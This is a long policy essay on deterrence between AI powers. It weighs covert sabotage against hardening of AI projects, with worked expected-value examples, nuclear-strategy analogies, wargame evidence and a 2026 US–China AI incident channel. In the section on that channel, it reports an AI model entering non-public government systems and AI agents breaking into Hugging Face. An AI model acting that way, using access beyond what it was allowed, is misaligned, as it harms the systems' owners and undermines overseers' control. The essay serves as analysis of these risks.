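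In the example with 50 steps, the owner would gain 100 from completing the whole project and lose 500 in a war. If it is sure of completing the project, it should stop only if it thinks the chance of war is above 20 percent. If the threatened punishment were a loss of 150, such as the destruction of several major ports, the chance would have to exceed 67 percent. Sanctions that caused a loss of 50 would not be enough even if they were certain.

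A larger punishment can therefore deter at a lower probability, but the threat of it is usually harder to believe. Suppose the owner sees a 40 percent chance of strikes on its ports and only a 5 percent chance of major war. The expected loss is 60 from the strikes and 25 from the war. Neither threat would stop the project on its own, and the threat of war is less effective.

Sabotage makes punishment more effective by reducing what the owner expects to gain. If saboteurs would leave the owner only a 40 percent chance of completing the project, continuing is worth 40, and an 8 percent chance of war is enough to deter the owner. When hardening makes success certain again, the chance of war needed to deter the owner rises to 20 percent. The rival can then no longer prevent success through sabotage, and it also needs the owner to take its threat of war more seriously.

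The rival would lose 200 from the whole project and 500 from a war, so it should not accept more than a 40 percent chance of war. Any risk between 20 and 40 percent would stop the owner and still be acceptable to the rival, but these are extraordinary risks. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. A rival would have to convince the owner that it would accept a risk almost that high over an AI project.

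A rival could more easily threaten an owner without nuclear weapons, because the rival would suffer much less in a war. If it would lose only 100 in the war, it would rather fight than lose 200, and the owner would have good reason to believe its threat. In a war with a nuclear power, both sides would suffer the harm that makes the threat frightening.

### Punishing a project before it succeeds

A state normally punishes an act it wanted to prevent after the act has happened. Mazarr points out that MAD worked this way, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is a form of preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

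A completed superintelligence might leave the rival unable to retaliate. An owner that expected this would not fear punishment after the project succeeded. The rival would have to start a preventive war, using its nuclear weapons while they still worked and before anyone knew whether the project would give its owner such power.

The project's owner could also still retaliate against an early nuclear attack. It would not yet have a superintelligence to protect its cities, but it would have its submarines and missiles. The rival would bring immediate nuclear war on itself to avoid domination that might never happen. Destroying the owner's cities would not necessarily stop a project in a bunker, so the rival might suffer the war and still face the superintelligence.

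If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a state that lost the race, a threat to attack the unfinished project is hard to believe for a different reason. The rival would gain too little from a war during development, because it could wait and punish the owner later for anything the owner did with the technology.

A rival is most likely to attack early if it thinks it may soon lose its nuclear deterrent. To convince the owner of this, the rival would have to reveal how vulnerable it thought its forces were, and the owner might then see more value in finishing the project. Sanctions and trade restrictions avoid this problem because the rival can impose them at any time and lift them if the owner complies. The owner would readily believe a threat to impose them, but in the example above they would have to cost the owner more than 100 to make it stop.

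## Does losing covert options make crises more dangerous?

A government that can secretly sabotage a rival's AI project does not have to convince anyone that it would go to war. Both sides can also keep the dispute quiet, which may stop it from growing. If sabotage works this way, hardening AI projects removes a protection against war. But sabotage also gives the victim a grievance, sometimes over a project that was never dangerous, so some crises would not begin if sabotage were impossible.

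### Secrecy in limited wars

The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that covert action can help rivals keep a war limited. He studied foreign interventions in several twentieth-century conflicts and found that governments often knew about each other's secret operations and helped to hide them. From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over North Korea in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence found out, but the US government kept quiet because the news would have brought demands to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet government kept its pilots away from the front line so that none would be captured. Each government could see from the other's restraint that it wanted to avoid a wider war.

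A rival could sabotage an AI project in the same spirit. Suppose Chinese hackers ruin an American training run. Washington learns that Beijing objects to the project strongly enough to use up access that may have taken years to obtain. It can protest privately or hack a Chinese laboratory in return, and neither leader has made a public promise to keep. Washington can also slow the project without appearing to give in. The weeks lost to repairs give diplomats time to talk.

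Sabotage cannot be perfectly deniable and also send a message. If the Americans think a software bug ruined a training run, they learn nothing about China's limits. To communicate, a saboteur has to leave some evidence of its identity or privately admit what it did, and the victim may then feel it has to respond.

Carson's cases also differ from an attack on an AI project. The Soviet pilots were defending an ally in a third country, while saboteurs would be damaging a project on American soil that Washington might consider vital to its security. A serious attack would also be harder to keep secret, because an AI company's employees, investors and customers may notice it, and the company may have to tell some of them. A government could keep the secret more easily if it ran the project itself on an isolated site, but a rival would struggle to sabotage such a project.

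### Cyberattacks in place of bombs

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved airstrikes, then called them off, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate. American officials told reporters that on the same day the military had attacked computer systems used by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran did not openly retaliate for the hacking. The cyberattack may have helped Trump avoid a military strike in June, but it did not settle the wider dispute. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq.

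Broader research also suggests that hacking rarely leads to violence. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider reviews wargames, survey experiments, and studies of large sets of cyber incidents and of hacking during conventional wars. This evidence suggests that crises involving cyber operations are no more violent than others, and that the operations sometimes make a crisis more stable.

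Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that cyberattacks are a poor tool for coercion, because the damage is often temporary, as it was with Stuxnet, and a method of attack is hard to develop and keep working. Another is that people may react less emotionally to hacking than to bombs. A third is that civilian and military systems depend on each other, which gives a government reason to hold back.

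This evidence does not show that access to sabotage prevents war. Governments may choose hacking in disputes they never intended to fight over, in which case those crises would have stayed calm anyway. Most cyber operations are spying, theft or minor disruption, which victims may tolerate because the effects are small. Sabotage that replaced a war over superintelligence would need much larger effects, and the more effectively it stopped an AI project, the less we could infer from past restraint about how the victim would react.

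### Surveys and wargames

In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Schneider told Americans about attacks on the United States that did comparable damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation for cyberattacks. This suggests that people distinguish between hacking and physical force, and that the distinction does not depend only on the amount of damage.

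If that is right, a president would face less public pressure to order airstrikes after a cyberattack than after a bombing. But respondents were reacting to a short description, without casualties on television or politicians demanding revenge. They were also ordinary members of the public, and officials who thought a cyberattack had ended their country's lead in superintelligence might be much angrier than voters.

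Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied decisions closer to war in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). In their wargame, 580 players formed teams that acted as the leaders of a state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own command system was vulnerable, some had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and some had neither.

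Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The larger danger came from teams with the cyber weapon, because confidence in it encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. But vulnerability encouraged some teams to give lower-level commanders authority to launch or to automate parts of the decision, which would make an accidental launch more likely.

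The survey suggests that people may respond mildly to a cyberattack, but these results suggest that a government with a powerful cyber weapon may take risks it would otherwise avoid. By analogy, a state confident that it could disable a rival's AI project might issue demands it would not make if the project were hardened. The analogy is limited because an attack on a nuclear command system could help a state win a war, whereas an attack on a training run would mainly delay the rival.

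### Exercises about AI

Abecassis's essay for MIRI draws on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which people play governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, but this only slowed them. Abecassis calls the result a stable dynamic, though he says his sample is limited.

His observation supports part of the case for leaving projects open to sabotage, since the teams could attack each other repeatedly without the situation getting out of control. It gives less support to the hope that sabotage can replace war, because a team that seriously feared its rival's superintelligence would still have had to decide what to do when the slowed project neared completion.

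Players in another game, Intelligence Rising, sometimes went further. Its teams, usually four, represent technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that when governments think they are falling behind, they sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying AI that would transform the world. The game's developers have become more worried about this over time. They also found that chip supply disruptions slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

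Games like these are useful for finding options that planners have overlooked, but they are poor evidence of how often something would happen. The players' decisions put no real country at risk, and many players know one another or already share a view of AI. The organisers also influence the result. If they set a rule that a successful hack delays a project by three months, the hack will slow the project but not stop it, whatever the players decide.

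A better test would give many teams the same crisis and allow only half of them to use sabotage. Researchers could then compare how often each half turned to military force. Neither Abecassis nor Axios reports such a comparison, so the exercises cannot show what hardening would change.

### How sabotage can start a crisis

An intruder in a developer's network may be spying or preparing sabotage, and the early steps of both look much the same. Chinese spies might enter an American laboratory's network only to check that no intelligence recursion had begun. If the developer found them, it could reasonably fear that they were about to sabotage its work. The United States might then retaliate even though China had not planned an attack.

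A developer expecting sabotage may also see it where there is none. Large training runs are often interrupted. In 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day, and traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If one such fault destroyed months of work during a tense period, investigators might blame a foreign government before they found the real cause. The owner of a well-hardened project would be less likely to make this mistake, because it would have better records and more reason to trust its defences.

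Harmful code can also reach systems its makers did not intend to damage. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. The United States responded mainly by publicly blaming Russia, imposing sanctions and bringing criminal charges. That restraint is reassuring, but NotPetya did not disable American military systems or spread during a confrontation between nuclear powers.

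Schneider thinks the attacks most likely to cause escalation are those that exploit trust in data to impair decisions. AI sabotage could carry this risk if armed forces used a developer's models to interpret satellite images or radar signals. A saboteur who tampered with a model might intend only to delay research, but the victim could think its early-warning system was under attack. Bombing creates a similar risk when conventional and nuclear forces share equipment.

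Sabotage may also fail without the saboteur knowing. Suppose Chinese intelligence believes it has set an American project back by a year, but the developer found the tampering and restored a clean copy within a week. Beijing relaxes until it discovers that the project is almost a year ahead of its estimate. Beijing then has less time to negotiate and may feel that the Americans deceived it.

Successful sabotage creates a different problem because it encourages more sabotage. A government that faces no consequences for ruining one training run has little reason to spare the next. In Root's simplest model, both countries end up sabotaging each other. Real governments could agree to stop, but neither could easily check that the other had stopped. Even if each attack is minor, a long series of them leads both governments to expect the worst of each other.

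### Mistaking a rival's progress

Sabotage is also dangerous if governments cannot tell which projects to attack. Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers distinguishes false positives, in which a government mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, from false negatives, in which it misses a real bid. In his example of a false positive, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. They begin sabotage, and China retaliates.

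Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centers as signs of progress. A better algorithm or a new model design could matter as much and would be harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models. Progress can also be sudden, and a government has to watch many separate laboratories. Rival states may also deliberately understate their progress to avoid sabotage.

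Spying could reduce these errors, but a spy checking whether a project is dangerous may learn how to copy it, so the owner has reason to treat all spying as theft. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each government wants to attack first because it expects the other to attack at the first suspicion of a breakthrough. A government that can no longer see its rival's work might find this pressure particularly hard to resist.

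Hardening keeps spies out, which makes both of Arnold's errors more likely. But it also removes sabotage, the easiest response to a false alarm. In his example, Washington retaliates because it has a sabotage plan ready. If it could only bomb the Chinese data centers, officials would probably want much better evidence before acting.

In the earlier worked example, sabotage was worthwhile once the rival put the chance of disaster above 7 percent, while a limited strike was worthwhile only above 37.5 percent. If the rival sabotaged projects that it correctly gave a 20 percent chance of disaster, four out of five of its targets would have been harmless. Hardening against sabotage would prevent all of those attacks, because the chance of disaster would be too low to justify a strike. At 40 percent, however, the rival would have reason to strike, and three out of five strikes would still hit harmless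 projects. Any of those strikes could start a war.

### One crisis with two possible courses

Suppose an American developer is training a large but ordinary model for the American government at an isolated site. It moves its best researchers there, they stop publishing, and the company buys far more chips than usual. Chinese analysts cannot see what the site is for, and they raise their estimate of the chance of disaster from 30 to 50 percent.

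First suppose the defences have a gap, because one engineer at the site works for Chinese intelligence. With the numbers from the earlier example, sabotage is worth 13 to China and a limited strike is worth 5, so Beijing chooses sabotage. The engineer corrupts the training data and the saved copies of the model, which delays the developer by six weeks. He also reports what the model is for, and Beijing lowers its estimate.

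The developer finds the damage and the FBI identifies the engineer. Washington could announce this and impose sanctions, but it may prefer to protest privately and later exchange the engineer for an American prisoner. China has learned that it was wrong, and the Americans have learned how worried China was, without either government moving any forces.

The sabotage could still lead to escalation. Investigators might find the engineer's code on a contractor's network that also serves a missile base, and conclude that China was preparing for war. The president might then order an attack on a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing might respond. Since the American project was harmless, none of this would have happened if China had been unable to sabotage it.

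Now suppose the site is fully hardened against sabotage. China sees the same worrying signs but has no agent inside. It asks Washington about the project and receives an honest answer, but a government hiding an intelligence recursion would give the same one. China asks to send inspectors, and Washington refuses because they could learn how to defeat the site's defences.

China may let the matter drop, since even a limited strike could start a war with a nuclear power. In the example, a strike would be worth no more to China than doing nothing if its expected loss from striking were 20 instead of 15. A slightly stronger fear of escalation would therefore be enough to prevent the attack and end the crisis.

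If Beijing is more frightened, it sets a private deadline and moves mobile missile launchers to show that it is serious. American satellites detect the launchers within hours. Commercial satellites detect them too, and the press reports the movement. The United States raises the alert level of its forces, and the president declares that no foreign government will decide what American companies may build. China's leaders must then either attack or back down publicly.

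In this second course, the most dangerous decision comes soon after the first suspicion, before China has learned anything new. The first course gave China an intermediate step that also corrected its mistake. The correction came largely from the engineer's report, so a spy who sabotaged nothing could have provided it, as could inspections if the two governments had agreed on them beforehand.

If the site really is running an intelligence recursion, the engineer's sabotage delays the work by six weeks, and his report raises China's estimate instead of lowering it. China would have better grounds for a strike and would know that its agent had probably been discovered. The sabotage would have postponed the decision about war, and the extra time would help only if the two governments used it to reach an agreement.

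### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two sides had already held a first exchange during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next was due in November.

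Two months later, in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had still said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. It is unclear whether the channel was working by early December.

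If it does work, it could help most when an AI system causes harm that nobody ordered. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If a model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing could have mistaken the accident for American hacking, and an early warning from Washington might have prevented retaliation. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for reporting incidents, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack.

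Washington cannot send a warning until it knows what happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to identify them as the likely source, according to its August technical report. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, cites the incident as a reason for the US and Chinese governments to keep talking. The incident also shows how long a government might have to wait for an explanation, even when the company responsible is not trying to hide anything.

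AI companies might not tell their governments about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. According to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, no American federal law requires them to. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that support from leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process" if agencies cannot evaluate models and set thresholds.

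The owner of a hardened project may also be unwilling to report an accident there, since the report could reveal how advanced the work is. In the second course of the imagined crisis, the channel would let Washington answer China's question faster, but it would not make the answer easier to believe. A state that had sabotaged a project could use the channel to deny having done so.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled partly on a maritime agreement between the two countries' armed forces. They argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But the maritime talks have stopped when relations were worst. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence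 minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Military contacts have since recovered. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. Regular meetings like these would let the people who handle AI incidents get to know their counterparts before an emergency, though they would help less if either government stopped answering at the start of a crisis.

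Trump and Xi also reached an understanding in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it afterwards, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. In Arnold's example, American sabotage plans might start automatically, and the understanding could reduce that danger. But in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent emphasises "major military" operations, and a government could argue that quietly corrupting a training run is not one.

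## Could hardening lead rivals to stop making threats?

The strongest argument for hardening comes from nuclear strategy. In the late 1950s, American strategists concluded that protecting nuclear weapons from surprise attack would make war less likely. If their reasoning applies to AI, rivals should come to see threats against a well-protected project as pointless.

### Why protected weapons can prevent war

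Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that many people in the 1950s were too optimistic in believing that nuclear war had become almost impossible because both superpowers had the bomb. One journalist had written that even an enemy with ten thousand missiles would be foolish to attack a country that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the bombs would probably never reach the enemy, because each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack, even if all ten were in strong shelters at separate places.

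In his view, a state deters attack through a second-strike capability, the ability to strike back after absorbing an attack. He listed six requirements for such a force. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy its targets despite any shelters. An enemy gains little by striking first against a force that can do all this.

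Protection also makes a government less likely to react rashly to a false alarm, because it can take time to check the alarm if its missiles would survive an attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied whether two rational opponents could end up at war because each becomes more likely to attack when it expects the other to.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5 percent for its own reasons, plus 0.8 times its estimate of the chance that the other side will attack. Both chances then settle at 25 percent, because 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 25. If both sides protect their missiles and the multiplier falls to 0.2, the chances settle at about 6 percent.

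Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the same concern with surprise attack can turn the usual case for disarmament into a case for larger arsenals. Suppose a state needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack in order to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the state has 200 missiles, an enemy can reduce them to 100 by firing 200. If it has 400, the enemy must fire 800, and if it has 800, the enemy must fire 2,400. A treaty that allows each side more missiles may therefore be safer than one that allows fewer.

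### How far the argument applies to AI

If the United States and China had equally advanced AI projects, both hardened even against large conventional attack, neither would have to worry that the other would wipe out its work overnight. Neither would therefore have to destroy the other's missile units first to protect its own project. As the earlier worked example showed, hardening this strong can lead even a frightened rival to do nothing. A government whose threats were repeatedly ignored would probably stop making them.

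A country with many data centers is harder to disarm than one with a few, as Schelling argued about missiles. An agreement that concentrated all frontier AI in a handful of places would simplify inspection but also make a disabling strike easier.

But overcoming protection can cost an attacker less than the protection costs the defender. Wohlstetter warned that each additional bomber base cost the United States much more than the extra weapon the Soviet Union would need to destroy it. The imbalance is probably worse for a data center that costs tens of billions of dollars. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent describes a study he led as an Air Force general on limiting the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack. It found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such defenses by attacking with more weapons, which would cost less than the defenses. Similarly, a developer that hardens its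 project only moderately may lead its rival to plan a bigger attack.

Protecting a missile in a silo gives an enemy no reason to hurry, because the missile will be no more dangerous next year than it is today. But an AI project keeps improving, and a rival may fear that it will eventually be able to find submarines or stop incoming warheads. Protecting that project could therefore give the rival a reason to act sooner.

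Hardening deters only by denial, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed. It does not add to the owner's ability to retaliate, because a surviving data center cannot strike back, and the owner's missiles and submarines could do so whether or not the project survived.

The comparison with nuclear forces works fairly well if Fearon is right that AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. The project would then be a valuable industry that its owner had made hard to attack. If the project could instead give its owner a decisive advantage, the comparison would support the opposite conclusion, because the project would threaten the rival's second-strike capability.

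Hendrycks and Khoja consider comparisons with second-strike forces unhelpful because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. If they are right, the long peace between nuclear powers is little evidence that MAIM would be stable.

### What the two RAND proposals would protect

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would not disrupt its progress, and would develop ways to counter the military power that rivals gained from AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race develops and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

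*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the strategy, lists some of the measures. They include dispersing and duplicating AI infrastructure, protecting key staff and creating two new agencies, one to watch foreign AI and one to speed up countermeasures. The reviewer sees a contradiction in the strategy, which relies on spotting dangerous uses of AI in time despite expressing doubt that states can recognise when a rival is close to AGI.

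The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because an AI breakthrough can happen on computers that nobody outside the project can see, while a new method of tracking submarines has to be tested at sea and then deployed. Two of the reviewer's other objections are harder to answer. Beijing might see the hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance, and an AI that rapidly improved itself could outpace any countermeasures.

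Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, keep up technologically and, most importantly in his view, become more resilient. This means protecting AI infrastructure through concealment, dispersal, hardening and active defences. It also means preparing the whole society for AI-driven attacks and accidents by improving cybersecurity, protecting infrastructure and practising how to run essential services when systems fail.

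Mazarr wants a state to keep enough ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect to get away with using superintelligence against it. This is much closer to Wohlstetter's idea than a bunker for computer chips is. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not remove the fear, because the two governments trust each other too little. Hardening would help because a developer whose project could survive an attack would depend less on its rival keeping the promise.

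His proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country total control. He expects leaders to notice this and stay calm. But he concedes that a single sharp threshold could upset that expectation. An intelligence recursion might be such a threshold, and a rival that had lost its spies could not easily tell whether the project's owner had reached it.

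### Whose fear does the protection reduce?

Burying a data center protects the United States' AI project, but China will fear that project as much as before, or more. China would feel safer if its own society and nuclear forces could withstand whatever the project produced.

In the earlier worked example, a rival would lose 100 if the project led to disaster. Suppose the rival spends several years making its submarines harder to find, isolating its military command systems and protecting its power grid, which reduces the loss to 50. A limited strike is then worthwhile only if the rival thinks disaster is at least 75 percent likely, up from 37.5 percent. A major attack is never worthwhile, because the rival would lose 40 by attacking and could prevent a loss of at most 35.

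Hardening the project against limited strikes led the most frightened rivals to start a major war when they stood to lose 100, but it leads all rivals to do nothing when they stand to lose 50. Hardening is therefore much safer if rivals have already protected themselves.

An owner that wants to harden its project safely thus has a reason to want its rival to have a second-strike capability. The United States is unlikely to help China hide its submarines, but it could avoid building weapons that seem intended to find them. Arms control thinkers took up a similar idea around 1960. Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* describes a new approach that accepted the ability to retaliate as the basis of security and tried to improve deterrence.

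The Rideout strategy would mainly reduce American fear of Chinese AI. This should make the United States less tempted to attack a Chinese project, but China would have to build its own defences to feel equally secure. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's strategy for competing in AI. If so, governments may have reasons to strengthen their societies even if they are not thinking about preventive war.

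Such measures would help less against loss of control. Backup power and secure networks might contain an AI system that caused a local accident, but they would offer little protection from a superintelligence working against humanity. A rival that mainly feared this outcome would still want to stop the project.

### The comparison with missile defence

Hendrycks and colleagues take a different lesson from the Cold War. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. A country able to stop most of its enemy's missiles might have struck first, because it would have had less to fear from retaliation. By analogy, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to leave their projects exposed and propose formal understandings not to fortify data centers. They warn that even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival.

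The ABM Treaty kept cities exposed but allowed both countries to protect their weapons. Each could defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site, and the treaty put no limit on hardening silos. In 1974 the two countries agreed to a limit of one defended site each.

A bunker for an AI project doesn't protect the owner's cities from nuclear attack, so it lacks the effect that made missile defences dangerous. The exception is a project that might produce a missile shield or a way to destroy the rival's weapons. Leaving such a project exposed would help preserve nuclear deterrence. The comparison with missile defences is therefore convincing only if AI could provide a decisive advantage, and in that case the comparison with protected missiles fails.

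AI would also be harder to keep vulnerable than cities were. Neither superpower wanted to be held hostage. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that they remained vulnerable mainly because missile defence is technically difficult and a few warheads do enormous damage. American AI is spread over many sites and several private companies, so deliberately leaving it open to attack would be physically and politically difficult. Mueller notes that a state cannot fully protect its AI to deter an attack while keeping it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival.

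The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 and now plans a national missile shield called Golden Dome. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) criticises the administration for its missile defence plans and for abandoning arms control. It argues that a state needs only enough protected weapons to retaliate, and that going beyond this suggests aggressive intentions. A government that rejects limits on missile defence seems unlikely to accept limits on protecting its data centres.

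China would also have to consider the bunker and the shield together. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter warns that a force able to blunt an enemy attack might suggest that its owner plans to strike first, unless the owner could also retaliate after a well-coordinated surprise attack. The United States could retaliate, which should reassure China somewhat. But if American AI might one day make the shield effective, China could still see the bunker and shield as preparation for a first strike.

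### Could anyone verify a ban on fortification?

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause in AI development partly because a treaty without verification would be "toothless". The understanding they propose about fortification would need verification too. They suggest that AI systems could inspect data centers without revealing secrets, but these inspections are meant to show what the computers are doing, not how well the site can resist attack.

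Burying an AI project would be hard to hide from satellites, but governments might disagree about what the images showed. In 1983 American intelligence found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989. A similar dispute over a bunker could easily last longer than an AI race.

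Active defences would be harder to regulate. Since Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers, any operator within range of a hostile country has had good reason to want drone defences. The ABM Treaty dealt with a related problem by allowing air defences but forbidding either side to adapt or test them for use against long-range missiles. An agreement on data centers could make a similar distinction, although a country could move mobile missile defences to a site within days.

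Limits on protection against hackers would be almost impossible to verify. To prove that a laboratory was still vulnerable to sabotage, its owner would have to let the rival look for weaknesses. The owner would then want to fix whatever the rival found. Any agreement would therefore probably cover bunkers and missile defences but not network security.

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for an agreement that leaves out what is hardest to verify. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how the superpowers tried to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. They could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site, and visits also gave inspectors a chance to spy. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

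A ban that covered only bunkers could still be useful. It would preserve the option of a limited strike, so a very frightened rival would not have to choose between a major war and doing nothing. It would also remove the incentive to attack before a bunker was complete. But it would not restore the rival's ability to sabotage the project, and an owner that feared limited strikes would give up real protection.

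Hardening might even help inspectors identify military AI. In their chapter of the RAND and Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that the superpowers at first deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles to hardened silos in remote areas, while space rockets still stood above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that running military AI on isolated networks with distinct hardware could make it similarly recognisable.

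The idea works only if dangerous AI development stays at those sites, but an ordinary commercial data center could do much of the same work. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so mixed that thorough inspections would reveal too many secrets.

### Fewer big wars, more small ones

Even if hardening stopped threats of major war, it could encourage smaller conflicts. The political scientist Glenn Snyder observed in 1965 that when both sides are confident neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel safer fighting in more limited ways. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, developed this idea, which scholars call the stability-instability paradox.

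The Kargil war is a common example. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. Many analysts think Pakistan's leaders expected nuclear weapons to keep India from widening the war. India fought to regain the positions but kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line. The war stayed limited, but the two countries' nuclear weapons had not prevented it.

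Similarly, if the United States and China became sure that neither would attack the other's AI project, each might worry less that a smaller clash would escalate. They might hack each other's companies more freely or take greater risks at sea. Mueller expects major war between great powers to remain the easiest kind of attack to deter, because everyone can see how great the losses would be. Limited attacks can seem to carry little risk and are easier to hide, but they can also grow into larger conflicts.

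Jervis doubted that stability at the nuclear level would make smaller wars safe, because neither side could be sure that a limited war would stay limited. The stability-instability paradox is also weaker if a rival thinks AI may soon undermine its nuclear weapons, since it would then have no confidence in the nuclear balance.

Fearon describes another possible restraint. If each side can secretly penetrate the other's military networks, neither can be sure its own systems will work when it needs them, so both may hesitate to begin a complicated operation. He considers this a mild effect that depends on the two sides being about equally good at hacking. If one side could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling the other's, its conventional forces would become much more dangerous.

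### What rivals might do instead

A rival that stops making threats may still be willing to use force. A threat gives the project's owner time to move chips, raise alert levels and prepare a response, so a rival that has decided to attack would do better to keep quiet. The owner would have to watch the rival's forces, because silence could mean either that the rival has accepted the project or that it is preparing to attack.

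A rival that has given up on both threats and force could put its effort into racing. It is most likely to do so if it is close behind, has enough chips and expects the winner's lead to last. Hardening encourages racing in one way, because a rival that can no longer steal the leader's work has to do the research itself. But it discourages racing by countries that are too far behind to catch up, such as Russia.

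The rival might also harden its own project, most likely if it has made enough progress to fear an attack by the leader. Security measures would then slow both projects somewhat, and neither government could easily see how far the other had got. A rival that was more worried about its nuclear deterrent would probably spend the money on missiles and submarines instead. China is already expanding its nuclear arsenal, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Such an expansion may make China less afraid of what an AI project could do, and so less tempted to attack it, even though the expansion looks like an arms race.

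Economic pressure makes the most sense for a rival that controls something the project still needs. In April 2025, after American tariff increases, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets made from them. The controls forced Ford to stop production at its Chicago plant for a week in May. In July the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed that spring, which was a useful concession to China but a much smaller one than halting an AI project. This kind of pressure would weaken once the project's owner had stockpiled what it needed or found other suppliers.

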